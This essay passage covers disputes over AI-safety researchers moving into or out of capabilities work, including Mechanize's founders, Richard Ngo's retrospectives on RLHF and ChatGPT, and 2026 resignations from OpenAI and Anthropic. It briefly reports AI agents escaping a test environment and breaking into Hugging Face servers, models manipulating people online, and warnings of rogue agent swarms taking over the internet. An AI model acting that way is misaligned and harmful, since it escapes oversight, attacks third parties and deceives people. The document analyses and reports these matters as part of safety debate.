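Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, replied "You are a traitor" to Besiroglu's announcement on X. Barnett wrote on the EA Forum that a prominent member of the community had called him a "sellout and traitor" merely for co-founding an AI company. He still considered himself an effective altruist but thought slowing AI down had become a "sacred" value in a movement that was supposed to follow the evidence.

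A commenter answered that the complaint was about money. In the commenter's view, Barnett had taken funds from people who wanted to make AI safer and was now, allegedly, using the results to make it more capable. (The commenter had first described the funders as wanting to slow AI down, and corrected this when somebody objected.)

Barnett called this false. He said he had never taken money earmarked for slowing AI down and used it to speed AI up. He added that Mechanize was a new company with separate funding, and that its founders did not plan to "meaningfully" use benchmarks, datasets or tools from their previous jobs. Another commenter pointed out that "meaningfully" could still allow a lot of use. Barnett thought it unfair that people kept treating an accusation as credible when nobody had offered evidence for it. He compared this to the behaviour of a cult, but later regretted the comparison.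 The commenter replied that many in the community had once trusted assurances from OpenAI and from Sam Bankman-Fried, the EA donor convicted of fraud, and had since learned to ask questions.

To prove misuse, the critics would have to show that the founders broke the terms of a grant, or that work at Mechanize depends on something Epoch made with safety money. Nobody in the discussion showed either. Outsiders would also find this hard to check, since both organisations build tests for AI models and much of what the founders took with them was in their heads. One critic thought it would be surprising if the founders' knowledge of AI trends had played no part in their decision to start a company. No doubt it played a part, but employers can't ask people to forget what they have learned, and funders who pay for public research on AI trends have to expect AI companies to read it.

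The better argument against the founders applies even if they misused nothing. One commenter called the launch of Mechanize a "burning of the commons". Funders had been willing to support forecasters with a wide range of opinions, which is good for forecasting. If some of those forecasters then use their skills and reputation to speed AI up, funders may start to hire only people who agree with them. Another commenter imagined a lawyer who builds a career at an environmental charity and then goes straight to a timber company for a large salary. Most people would think badly of the lawyer, though the charity has no claim on anyone's whole career. The same commenter thought that people do have a duty of this kind to those who have supported them, at least for a time. But the commenter wasn't convinced that it applied to Barnett's situation at Epoch, and so probably wouldn't have blamed him.

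The critics would need to show that Epoch's funders reasonably expected something different, and ideally that some became more cautious afterwards. Epoch's early appeals on the EA Forum are some evidence of that expectation. But Epoch also delivered the research it had promised, and one commenter who disagreed with Barnett about AI called the arrangement a fair trade between people with different values. Someone else suggested that an organisation whose views change a lot should offer to return unspent donations. That seems sensible if donors were supporting a cause, but harder to apply if they were paying for information.

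Barnett's defenders also made a simpler argument, that he had never hidden his views. He had argued publicly and at length against slowing AI down for at least two and a half years before the launch, so it is hard to accuse him of betraying a cause he had openly criticised to its supporters. This argument clears him entirely only if the people paying for his work knew his views, which his public record makes likely. The defence is weaker for Besiroglu because, as a co-founder of Epoch, he had helped decide how it presented itself. One critic blamed him more than Barnett for that reason.

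Some people suspected that Mechanize had shaped its founders' opinions. In a discussion on *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, one participant thought the founders had held similar views well before the company existed, so a wish to justify their jobs couldn't explain them. Someone replied that in a comment from about two years earlier, Barnett had predicted much the same future but had seemed to feel quite differently about it and about what people should do. If that reading is right, Barnett made his forecast before the company existed but may have become enthusiastic about it only after the company was founded.

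In another thread, somebody turned the same suspicion on MIRI, arguing that its staff have a stronger financial reason to believe in AI risk than the founders of Mechanize have to doubt it, because the MIRI staff's skills are of no use anywhere else. A scornful reply argued, also without real figures, that AI companies would pay people like Yudkowsky and Soares well over a million dollars a year, and that their endorsement would be worth far more.

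### A disagreement from 2010

The argument is older than Epoch. In 2010 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, a former director of research at the Singularity Institute (later MIRI), published an essay against what he called the institute's "Scary Idea". This was the claim that anyone who built advanced AI without first proving it safe would very probably wipe out humanity.

Goertzel accepted that advanced AI could be dangerous, but complained that nobody at the institute had written down a careful argument for such a strong conclusion. He agreed that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people, but argued that AI developers don't pick at random. He also doubted that human values are so fragile that getting them slightly wrong would be catastrophic. He thought safety probably couldn't be proved, so the best way to learn how to make AI behave well was to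 build early versions and study them.

That last argument sounds ordinary now, since much alignment research consists of experiments on existing models. Unlike Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, Goertzel was already trying to build human-level AI before he joined the institute, and he carried on after leaving it. So his colleagues might have thought him reckless, but they had little reason to think he had changed sides.

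### Moving without giving up the worry

Other people have moved from alignment to work that speeds AI up, or profits from it, without publicly renouncing their concern. Beren Millidge worked at Conjecture, an alignment company in London, and then went to Zyphra, which trains its own models. In September 2026 he appeared in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) as one of several researchers from what Patel called "openish companies". His appearance shows that he is close to the frontier of capabilities work, but not why he changed jobs or whether he has stopped worrying.

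Leopold Aschenbrenner set out his concerns in a 2023 EA Forum post. He estimated that about 300 people worked on alignment, compared with perhaps 100,000 machine learning researchers overall. OpenAI's team for aligning superhuman AI had about seven people, out of some 400 at the company. He expected RLHF to fail once models became too clever for people to judge, and wrote that nobody was "on the ball". But he also thought the problem was solvable, and wanted a much larger effort, with the best machine learning researchers and billion-dollar projects.

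He later joined OpenAI's superalignment team, which had the same goal. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, and he then started an investment fund focused on AI. He didn't choose to leave, so he doesn't fit the usual pattern of an exit. The 2023 post shows that he took the danger seriously a year earlier, but it can't explain why he started the fund. Somebody who expects AI to transform the economy has an obvious reason to invest in it, whether or not they are afraid of it.

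People could also dispute whether running such a fund is capabilities work. An investor who puts new money into an AI company helps it buy chips and hire researchers. One who buys existing shares from another investor gives the company nothing directly, though a higher share price makes it easier for the company to raise money later. Mechanize's founders are a clearer case, because they announced that they wanted to automate the economy and then built tools for doing it.

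## Concluding that alignment research did harm

The founders of Mechanize set out to speed up AI. Richard Ngo thinks many alignment researchers also sped it up, while believing, or at least saying, that they were making it safer. Ngo joined DeepMind in 2018, left in 2020 to do research at Cambridge, and went to OpenAI in 2021. He now works on agent foundations, the attempt to find a mathematical theory of how goal-seeking systems reason. He had mostly dismissed this work during his first five years in the field.

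In 2026 Ngo began publishing a series of retrospectives on LessWrong. The second, *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026), argues that work done in the name of alignment contributed heavily to the capabilities of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. He has given up on "alignment research" as a rallying cry but still thinks that some version of the alignment problem is real and extremely important, and that people close to the field are making most of the progress on it.

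### How safety work could speed AI up

Ngo describes the field's plan as advancing alignment faster than capabilities. As effective altruism grew, researchers increasingly justified projects by their marginal effect, meaning the difference a project makes given what everyone else will do. To estimate this, a researcher has to imagine what would have happened without the project. Nobody can observe that, and many scenarios are possible, so someone who already wants to do the project can usually choose one that makes it look helpful. Looser goals, such as buying time for later alignment work, make this even easier.

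Ngo thinks colleagues didn't object because they were afraid to criticise powerful people in public and too ready to assume that everyone was reasoning honestly. A commenter who joined DeepMind's communications and policy staff in 2018 remembers similar caution there. Researchers who were asked about existential risk were supposed to say that such alarmism came from science fiction. Changing this took months of internal argument, though the commenter blamed middle layers of the organisation rather than its leaders.

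Ngo uses the word "pessimization" for the process by which people produce the opposite of their stated goals. The term covers any push in the wrong direction, not just the worst possible outcome. He isn't sure that faster AI has been bad for the world, because he doesn't trust anyone's predictions on that scale, including his own. But he is confident that people who tend to produce the opposite of what they intend shouldn't have great power, and that nobody should trust a community that fails to hold them accountable.

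One example from the first retrospective shows how misleading a marginal estimate can be. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million and received a seat on its board. Donors had pledged $1 billion, so the grant looked like an extra 3 percent. But OpenAI received only about $133 million in donations, which made the grant more than a fifth of the total.

### From RLHF to ChatGPT

Around 2018, Christiano and others were proposing methods of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI whose work is too difficult for people to check unaided. Geoffrey Irving, for example, suggested having AIs debate each other while a person judged. RLHF was supposed to be a first step towards such methods, but Ngo thinks researchers never really moved beyond it.

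OpenAI's work on RLHF led to InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. Ngo thinks a far-sighted person who cared only about capabilities would have done little of this work differently.

People also gave safety reasons for building larger models. Dario Amodei, who ran OpenAI's safety team before co-founding Anthropic, pushed to scale up from GPT-1 to GPT-2 and GPT-3. In 2019 he told the journalist Karen Hao that he wanted a model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". Ngo believes Irving supported this strategy and Christiano opposed it.

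By 2021 John Schulman was working on WebGPT, which let a language model browse the internet. Ngo remembers Schulman arguing that models would be more honest if they could look things up, and several researchers who cared about alignment joined the project. Someone on the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web", because it kept the question-and-answer format and the RLHF but dropped the unreliable browsing. A commenter formerly on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team recalls telling everyone involved that the honesty argument was obviously bad. If that memory is accurate, people could have seen the problem at the time.

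ChatGPT then brought many billions of dollars into AI. Ngo doesn't remember how the team behind it justified the launch, but he expects they thought somebody else would release something similar if they didn't. His best evidence against that excuse is that the people most likely to do so were other safety researchers who justified themselves the same way.

Irving was the rival at DeepMind. He had moved there from OpenAI and persuaded his new colleagues to take language models seriously. In 2020 he and Jack Rae began work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Irving then led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. The Sparrow paper's title presents the work as improving alignment, but Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

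People at DeepMind also argued that language models were a safer route to human-level AI than reinforcement learning. Ngo suspects this was insincere, since anyone afraid of reinforcement learning should have hesitated to pioneer RLHF. That inference is weak, because someone can share Christiano's fear of heavy reinforcement learning and still use a little of it to improve a model that has learned nearly everything from human text.

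Anthropic's first paper described a general-purpose assistant meant to be helpful, honest and harmless. The company's researchers wrote that earlier alignment work had lacked general, highly capable AI to study, and that it was now time to "tackle alignment directly". Ngo finds this absurd, because they were inventing the assistant to have something to align, and it became the predecessor of Claude. Anthropic later replaced much of the human feedback with AI feedback, which Ngo considers a retreat from the aim of letting people verify what AI does.

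Ngo gives Anthropic credit for not releasing Claude before ChatGPT. He also accused Amodei of being unwilling to hold back OpenAI's paper on scaling laws, which describe how models improve predictably as they grow. A commenter replied that OpenAI had held the paper back for about six months, and Ngo withdrew the claim.

Another commenter and their team had measured the overlap between safety and capabilities. They found that scores on about half of the safety benchmarks they tested were highly correlated with general capabilities. These included benchmarks for how well a model matches human preferences, which is what RLHF trains for. A lab can therefore report progress on a safety benchmark without having done anything specifically for safety. The correlation doesn't prove that safety research made models more capable, since a generally better model may do better on most tests.

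### How much RLHF contributed

Christiano has defended his work on RLHF. He thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had used supervised learning to train it to imitate examples of good dialogues. If he is right, RLHF added little to the boom that followed.

Ngo responds with a result from OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT. Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model. Ngo adds that the larger model had been trained with supervised learning, which would make the result a striking victory for RLHF over Christiano's alternative.

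But the headline comparison in the InstructGPT paper is with ordinary GPT-3. InstructGPT had supervised training on answers written by people, followed by RLHF, and ordinary GPT-3 had neither, so the comparison can't show how much RLHF added. Ngo also cites a figure in the paper that compares the models with a supervised model with 175 billion parameters. His argument depends on that comparison, and the sentence he quotes can't replace it.

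Beth Barnes, who also works on AI safety, pointed out that RLHF trains a model to please raters, so a test of what raters prefer is likely to make the model look better than it is. Ngo first wrote that this didn't change his point much. When a commenter asked why, he conceded that it could plausibly bring the hundredfold difference in size "a long way down".

Ngo also mentions Sydney, an early Bing chatbot that he says was trained without RLHF and gave fairly unhinged answers. One badly behaved chatbot isn't enough to show that supervised learning on good dialogues would have failed. Ngo's stronger objection is that Christiano published impressive results for RLHF and then left them out when assessing its impact. That is a good reason to trust the assessment less, but it isn't evidence of how popular ChatGPT would have been without RLHF.

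A different commenter found some unexpected support for Christiano in Eliezer Yudkowsky's praise of a follow-up paper, in which OpenAI used RLHF to train models to write summaries. Yudkowsky liked that the researchers had realised the method would break down if they pushed it too far, and had measured how far they could go. Ngo said this moved him a bit towards thinking RLHF had been a reasonable bet that only looks bad in hindsight.

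### Speeding up now to avoid a jump later

Defenders of this work also commonly argued that it reduced an overhang, which is unused room for fast progress. If researchers know how to build powerful AI but nobody has spent much on it, someone could suddenly spend a hundred times more and cause a dangerous jump. Christiano argued that avoiding RLHF would slow progress at first but lead to "faster and more abrupt change later". He also thought it would be significantly better if training transformative AI cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion, since that would leave less room for a sudden increase in spending.

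Suppose that developers who start now will reach dangerous AI in six years and spend the last two working with nearly dangerous models. If they wait, cheap chips will pile up, and they will reach dangerous AI in seven years, with only six months in the nearly dangerous stage. Waiting adds a year overall but takes 18 months away from that last stage. People who think safety research and regulation will mostly happen once there are nearly dangerous models to study should therefore prefer the early start, while those who think every year is equally useful should prefer to wait.

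The case for an early start fails if starting early attracts so much money that the last stage still takes only six months. Dangerous AI would then arrive after four and a half years, with nothing gained. Ngo thinks something like this has been happening, and notes that AI investment made up 39 percent of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025.

He also complains that people used the argument to justify speeding up one ingredient of AI after another, each time assuming that some other ingredient would limit the pace. The last of these limits was the supply of chips. But many people in AI safety now take seriously the possibility of a "software-only singularity", in which AI rapidly improves its own software without needing more chips. Ngo doesn't expect one, but he thinks anyone who does should stop counting on a chip shortage to slow AI down.

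A commenter replied that even this process would go more slowly with fewer chips, so an early start would still be better. Another agreed in principle but thought AI would probably begin improving itself just as spending on chips was growing fastest, which would be close to the worst possible timing. Of the justifications Ngo attacks, the overhang arguments have held up worst. Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, called them bad or half-baked in retrospect, though he thinks most of Christiano's other arguments look solid.

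### What Ngo says about himself

Ngo counts himself among the people who went wrong. He says money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI. While writing the retrospective, he reread one of the few early posts to discuss the community's reluctance to criticise AI companies, and was horrified to find that he had strongly downvoted it. He thinks he had been scared of alienating OpenAI.

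Ngo also gave Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, the benefit of the doubt. In 2022 or 2023, Altman told him that faster progress on algorithms would help with a possible overhang in computing power. Ngo now describes his reaction as "flinching away" from the thought that he should stop taking Altman's claims at face value. He later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for chip factories, which would increase the supply of computing power, and concluded that Altman had been lying about his motives. Altman could have changed his mind, but Ngo's failure to consider that Altman might be lying still supports his point about deference.

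The main trigger for Ngo's departure from OpenAI was the break-up of a research team, and he didn't leave in protest. He could have stayed, but with much less freedom. He thinks he deserves more credit for leaving DeepMind in 2020, when he had less money and prestige. So the retrospective is a better guide to what he now thinks of the work than to why he left.

A desire for prestige seems to explain Ngo's own choices better than Christiano's. One commenter pointed out that Christiano and Jacob Hilton, who had worked on WebGPT, both left OpenAI for a small organisation that does alignment theory. Ngo replied that people get less out of an AI company after a few years there, so he wasn't surprised that some leave. That may be true, but it makes his explanation hard to test, because it fits both staying and leaving.

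### Weighing the harm against the good

In the comments on *What just happened?*, Marks explained what would persuade him to change careers. He accepted that he follows roughly the same policy as Christiano, and that he should stop if it made things worse. But he thought Ngo had listed the harms carefully and simply assumed the benefits were close to nothing.

Marks argued that things could be worse. Today's models could do a great deal of damage but mostly don't. They write out much of their reasoning in language people can read, and they are useful for tasks with no easily checked answer, such as investigating another model's behaviour. Marks also thought alignment research would inevitably help companies sell AI, because many of the most obvious faults in AI products are alignment faults.

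Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected, but put most of this down to luck. He declined to weigh the harms against the benefits because he doesn't think anyone can reliably estimate what would have happened otherwise. This is consistent, but it weakens his own claim that researchers pushed the world away from their goal, since that claim also depends on what would have happened without them.

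Another commenter wanted to say that someone has "pessimized" a goal only if they did worse than they would have by doing nothing. Under that definition, showing that safety researchers could have achieved more by staying out of capabilities work isn't enough to support the charge. Somebody else defended a narrower accusation, that researchers had said they would advance alignment ahead of capabilities, mostly advanced capabilities, and then began saying that what mattered was having careful people in charge. That accusation is easier to check because it depends on what people said and did at the time.

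Wei Dai objected that Ngo was too kind to the field's founders. In the first retrospective, Ngo had praised the clarity of the early rationalists and criticised Open Philanthropy for giving MIRI so little money. Dai replied that MIRI had planned to build a self-improving "Friendly AI" with a small team and perhaps only one philosopher. He said more funding in 2016 would have paid for the attempt.

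Ngo asked how Dai knew that MIRI still had this plan in 2016. Dai replied that MIRI had stated the plan around 2013 and that he could not remember MIRI ever clearly retracting it. Jessica Taylor, who had worked there, had also told him that MIRI was trying to recruit people for a serious push towards human-level AI. Dai added that by 2016 MIRI was moving towards a more limited AI for specific tasks.

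Ngo argued that MIRI's plan would at least have failed gracefully, because the first step was to solve the theory. This is a fair defence of the research MIRI did, but it is less reassuring about what the institute would have done if the theory had seemed to work. Dai's broader view that people are generally bad at strategy also casts doubt on Ngo's hope that a smaller group of honest researchers will do better.

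The field may also never have had the power to do what Ngo wanted. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a reply on LessWrong, argues that people who cared about safety lost most of the political battles inside OpenAI. Any agreement not to race would also have had to cover companies that never shared these concerns about safety. In July 2024, Meta's best model scored one point below Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a capabilities index, and a year later xAI's Grok 4 matched OpenAI's o3.

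Both examples date from after ChatGPT had shown what was worth building, so we can't infer from them how soon Meta or xAI would have built similar systems without it. A commenter on Ngo's post guessed that the safety community had brought AI forward by two to four years at most. The commenter meant this as reassurance, but two to four years is a serious loss to someone who thinks alignment needs more time.

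### Two people who wanted no further part in it

In June 2026 a former employee of an effective altruist organisation published a more personal account. The writer had joined straight from college, wanting to help people, and worked on projects with governments that cost tens of millions of dollars. They quit at 26, the month Sam Bankman-Fried's company FTX collapsed. Around the same time, OpenAI and Anthropic were starting to race each other, and it seemed to the writer that investment in AI safety had mainly sped AI up.

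The writer left burnt out and disillusioned rather than on principle, and for years felt vaguely guilty about no longer working on the world's biggest problems. Then a friend suggested that the best thing to do about existential risk from AI might be to stop working on AI altogether. The guilt went away, and the writer adopted a rule of not trying to have a big impact unless they were certain it would be good. They had a strong reason to like this rule, since it made leaving the responsible choice, but that doesn't make the rule wrong.

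A farewell post on the EA Forum is angrier. Its author thinks RLHF may be cruel to the models themselves, because it forces them to respond differently from how they seem to want to. He admits there may be "nothing behind the curtain", but he isn't sure enough to ignore the possibility of cruelty. He also blames people in AI safety for encouraging a race with China. He thinks a sane response would have been to slow down and build international institutions that everyone could trust.

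He had come to believe that effective altruism and rationalism were mostly about getting rich and living forever. At two community events, he writes, most people admitted this when he pressed them a little. A commenter replied that most effective altruists don't work on AI, and that nearly all of those working directly on other causes earn low salaries. Conversations at two events are weak evidence about a whole movement, though the author's disappointment is clear. He left the group chats, ended many friendships, and noticed that his hands had stopped shaking, but he still considers AI very dangerous.

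### Stopping when the effect is uncertain

The former employee's rule is too strict if taken literally, because almost nobody can be certain that an ambitious project will do good, and leaving one can also have bad effects. Ngo, commenting on the essay, agreed that the world would be better off if some people in AI safety stopped working on AI. But he thought certainty was far too much to require, and that people should practise not deceiving themselves instead.

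Another commenter made a better case for caution, arguing that many decisions about AI look slightly beneficial but have huge margins of error and produce no clear feedback for years. Meanwhile, there is a great deal of money and excitement behind building AI quickly, and this influences the arguments people hear and repeat. As a result, even an unbiased person may judge a decision too favourably. The commenter preferred smaller projects whose results people can see fairly soon.

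Suppose, for illustration, that the true effects of big AI projects average zero, with a standard deviation of 1, and that people's estimates are 2 points too high on average, with a random error whose standard deviation is 3. The corrected estimate is then the original minus 2, divided by 10 (1² + 3²). An estimate of 1.5 becomes −0.05, so the project is slightly worse than nothing. An estimate of 5 becomes 0.3, so the project is worth doing even though the chance that it does any good is only about 62 percent. A sensible rule would therefore reject projects that look only a little beneficial, but it wouldn't require near certainty.

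The usual reply is that if careful people hold back, the least careful will make the decisions. In early 2023, a Prague research group that Jan Kulveit works with discussed several ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to write out their thoughts. The group held back, publishing none of these ideas and working on theory instead. It then had trouble keeping staff and raising money, although its funding has improved since.

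Kulveit observed that people get almost no credit for steps they don't take. Daniel Kokotajlo earned a reputation for integrity by leaving OpenAI and warning the public about AI, but if he had been far-sighted enough never to join, he might have gone unnoticed. The same is partly true of Ngo. He admitted that his money and prestige from OpenAI should make people more sceptical of his advice, but thought a community that rewarded restraint would achieve more in the long run, even if it stayed small.

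Ngo also suggests that people should choose as if they were deciding for many others too. If the safety researchers at all three companies had done this before 2022, they might have held back together, and none could have used the others as an excuse. But one commenter expected that if everyone who fears AI followed Ngo's advice to quit, people without that fear would build it anyway. Both could be right about different times. Before ChatGPT, few people took human-level AI seriously and many of those who did knew each other, so they had some chance of delaying it together. By 2026 there were many more companies and far more money, and a few resignations would have much less effect.

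The reply also matters only for people who make decisions. If a company would soon replace a researcher with someone equally good, the researcher can't do much harm or good by leaving. Someone who can veto a launch has a stronger reason to stay, provided they would use the veto. The former employee had no such power over AI, so their leaving didn't hand control to anyone less careful.

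## Leaving an AI company while still worried about AI

The people who left AI companies most publicly in 2026 were mostly still worried about AI, and several left because of that worry. The same was true of some people who left earlier. Lichtenberg (2026) recalls in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger. A year later Jan Leike left OpenAI, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

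| Person | Job | Stated reason | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mrinank Sharma | Led a safeguards research team at Anthropic | Nothing specific, beyond a world in peril | Planned to study poetry |
| Zoë Hitzig | Research scientist at OpenAI | Advertising in ChatGPT | An essay in the New York Times |
| Joe Benton | Safety researcher at Anthropic | Companies are racing, and outsiders can't see what they are doing | A job at METR, which evaluates AI systems |
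| Jacob Coxon | Trained models at OpenAI, then Anthropic | The race to build superintelligence | Left the AI industry |
| David Robinson | Led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports | A culture of trial and error | An essay in The Atlantic |

### Objections to how a company works

AI was only one of the crises in Sharma's resignation letter, which Gizmodo reports had a footnote about a "poly-crisis", so Sharma's plan to study poetry need not mean a loss of interest in AI. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* adds that Sharma hoped to become "invisible". Someone who sees many connected dangers may come to doubt that safeguards for one company's models are worth their time, but this is a guess, since Sharma didn't make that argument.

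Hitzig's objection was more specific. Hitzig worried about what users had confided to ChatGPT, and also argued that advertising would give OpenAI a strong incentive to break its own rules. OpenAI said it would label the ads and that they wouldn't influence the chatbot's answers. But Hitzig expected the company to drop such promises once enough money depended on doing so, so repeating them doesn't address the objection. A rule that OpenAI couldn't change by itself would address it better.

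Robinson left OpenAI in late September after three and a half years. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) says he led the safety reports for 12 launches. Yicai's *OpenAI安全系统团队负责人辞职* (2026) says he headed the safety systems team and had once run policy planning.

OpenAI releases a system, looks for problems and then improves its guardrails. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes a passage in which Robinson wrote that this method "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures are growing as the systems become more capable. He wanted the kind of rigour people expect at a nuclear plant.

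Trial and error is a good way to learn as long as each error is small. Developers can correct a chatbot that gives bad advice, but they can't undo a break-in that an AI system has carried out. People can accept this argument without believing that AI will cause human extinction. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, but that hardly answers Robinson, who was objecting to the method of improving guardrails after each failure.

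### A researcher who trained models

Coxon worked on capabilities rather than safety. He researched pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, and gave up the work because he thought it was dangerous. The founders of Mechanize did roughly the reverse.

Jacob Coxon had long known about the danger of AI. *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us* (2026) reports that he came across Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school, and that a former colleague described him as a "normal researcher" who understood the risks about as well as his peers did. When he joined Anthropic, he considered it more cautious than OpenAI, according to the Korea Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

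Coxon resigned on 8 September in seven posts on X, which *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces. He wrote that many people at OpenAI hadn't absorbed what was at stake, and that people at Anthropic had but believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. He called this a "hubristic gamble" that no private company should take. He argued that solving alignment in a hurry makes sense only for someone extraordinarily confident that there is no better course. He was hopeful about agreements between American companies to slow down, but thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

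In an interview with Axios the next day, Coxon told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he expected the pressure to race would eventually make it cut corners. His accusation that Anthropic is acting irresponsibly is therefore based on its taking part in the race at all. He had worked at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before his shares would have vested, although he still has shares in OpenAI. Giving up the Anthropic shares is good evidence that he was sincere, but he could still be wrong about where the race will lead.

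His posts had more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's and about 1 million for Sharma's. Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to timing, because most Americans had turned against new data centres by then, and warns that a bigger audience doesn't make a claim more credible.

### From a safety team to an outside evaluator

Benton left Anthropic's safety team about a week and a half before Coxon resigned. He had meant to explain himself later, but Coxon's posts made him want to say more right away. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) announced that he was continuing his safety work at METR, a non-profit that assesses how safe AI companies' systems are.

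His essay starts from the fear that companies will build AI that can improve itself, and that progress may then go from fast to uncontrollable. He also fears that within a couple of years there may be AI agents smarter than any living person, with aims of their own and abilities that people can't effectively constrain, and that humanity may not survive this. He doesn't complain about how Anthropic treated him or his research.

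Benton then argues that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety, because falling behind would harm them too much. He mentions two kinds of incident from the months before he wrote. In July OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic's models had manipulated people on the internet. Anthropic had avoided anything as severe as the Hugging Face attack, but Benton attributes this partly to luck and insists that the problem isn't specific to one company.

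Safety staff are caught in the same competition. Benton says that if they quit, less conscientious people will take their place, and if they stay, they risk taking part in enormous harm.

Benton proposes that the companies hold back together. He thinks that even keeping AI progress at its present speed could be a win, since the companies want to go much faster. He is optimistic that people can build the technical tools for this, but they lack political will and legal protection. Companies that agreed to restrain themselves could face action under competition law.

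Benton chose METR because he doubts that the political will can develop while nobody outside the companies can see what their newest systems do. A company could lose control of its AI, or set off an explosion in its capabilities, without the public finding out. He wants companies to disclose how fast their systems are improving and how close they are to AI that improves itself. He also wants stricter reporting of incidents and near misses, minimum standards for the companies' safety plans, and independent checks that the companies follow them. He hopes his work at METR will show that such checks are possible.

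An employee may find the same fault as an outside evaluator, but the public has less reason to believe an employee who reports that all is well. That is a good reason to leave a safety team without thinking badly of it. METR had also just shown what an outsider can do by publishing a detailed report on the Hugging Face attack in late August.

The argument is weaker on what happens once people are informed, because better information may be necessary for political will but clearly isn't enough. By September, both the attack and Coxon's warnings were public. Lichtenberg reports that within about two days of Coxon's posts, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell". The same month, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to suspend AI development until there is a federal regulator. But President Trump rejected slowing down because he thought it would give China an advantage.

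METR also depends on the companies for access. OpenAI invited it to investigate the attack, but companies can usually choose not to invite an evaluator back. The compulsory standards Benton calls for would address this, but METR can't impose them.

### Agreeing with Coxon and staying

Evan Hubinger, who had managed Benton at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and kept his job. He put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10 percent. The Korea Times article correctly attributes this estimate to Hubinger, but the summary above it attributes the estimate to Anthropic, which will have misled some readers. *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* (Newport, 2026) quotes Hubinger's post, in which he used "we" for the belief that AI could kill all humans but "I personally think" for the number.

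The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* makes the same distinction and adds that a subjective probability for an unprecedented event isn't a measurement. Hubinger also called the risk from current models "low", so he was mainly worried about systems nobody has built yet. Benton vouches for his sincerity, noting that he had worked on these problems for almost a decade, since before there was money in language models.

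Lichtenberg counts Benton among the Anthropic staff who backed Coxon, but Benton had already left. The other employee still at Anthropic was Marks, the researcher who had asked Ngo to weigh benefits against harms. Marks wrote, in a personal capacity, that developers keep going partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believe less responsible rivals would otherwise get ahead. They have methods that nudge AI towards better behaviour, but none that reliably aligns it. The plan, so far as there is one, is to make AI good enough at alignment to align its successors better than people can align today's models. Marks stays because he hopes his research will make extinction less likely.

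Hubinger's position is reasonable even for someone as frightened as Coxon, because the two had different jobs. A pretraining researcher who resigns slows the company a little, while a safety researcher who resigns takes away some of the work that might prevent a disaster. Coxon and Hubinger could both have made the right choice even if they agreed on how likely every outcome was, unless safety research mostly helps the company go faster, as Ngo fears.

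The argument about less responsible rivals is weaker, since every company can use it. In February Anthropic withdrew a pledge to stop developing its models if it couldn't control their risks, saying that a pause by one company would let less cautious competitors dominate. The argument supports an agreement between companies much better than it supports any one company's decision to continue, and many of the people who stay seem to agree. In July more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies, including Marks, signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately slowing AI development.

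Anthropic had issued no response to Coxon's resignation when The Next Web reported it, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, soon responded himself. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes him as saying, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress so that safety work could catch up. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns* reports his warning that swarms of rogue agents could take over the internet in as little as six months.

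Amodei proposed that outside evaluators should work inside the leading companies with the same access as employees, and that companies in democratic countries should coordinate before seeking a global agreement that includes China. According to *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026), Anthropic immediately committed to accepting the evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. paddo concludes that Coxon and Amodei never disagreed about the facts, which seems mostly right. They disagreed about whether to keep building AI while the world works out an agreement.

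Outsiders were less sympathetic to the people who stayed. Newport, a computer scientist, thought their replies were more shocking than the resignation. He argued that the danger comes from a narrow type of AI agent that has hacking tools and few restrictions and runs for days without supervision. He claimed that companies could stop developing such agents with almost no effect on their expected revenue. If so, staff who are afraid of AI could stay and refuse to work on them. But Newport gave no figures for the lost revenue, and an agent that can work for days without help could also replace a lot of paid labour. He also accused the Anthropic researchers of declaring no interest in stopping. This is unfair to Marks, who had signed the July letter and mentioned it in the post Newport was criticising.

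### Leaving without a grievance

Geoffrey Irving, who had led the development of Sparrow at DeepMind, joined the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that researches risks from AI, in April 2024 and became its chief scientist. In *Reflections on AISI*, he says he is leaving for family reasons, to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area. He calls AISI his favourite job so far, plans to keep advising it, and invites experienced researchers to apply for his post. He will start a non-profit that does alignment research using a range of approaches, because he doesn't think any single one is very likely to work.

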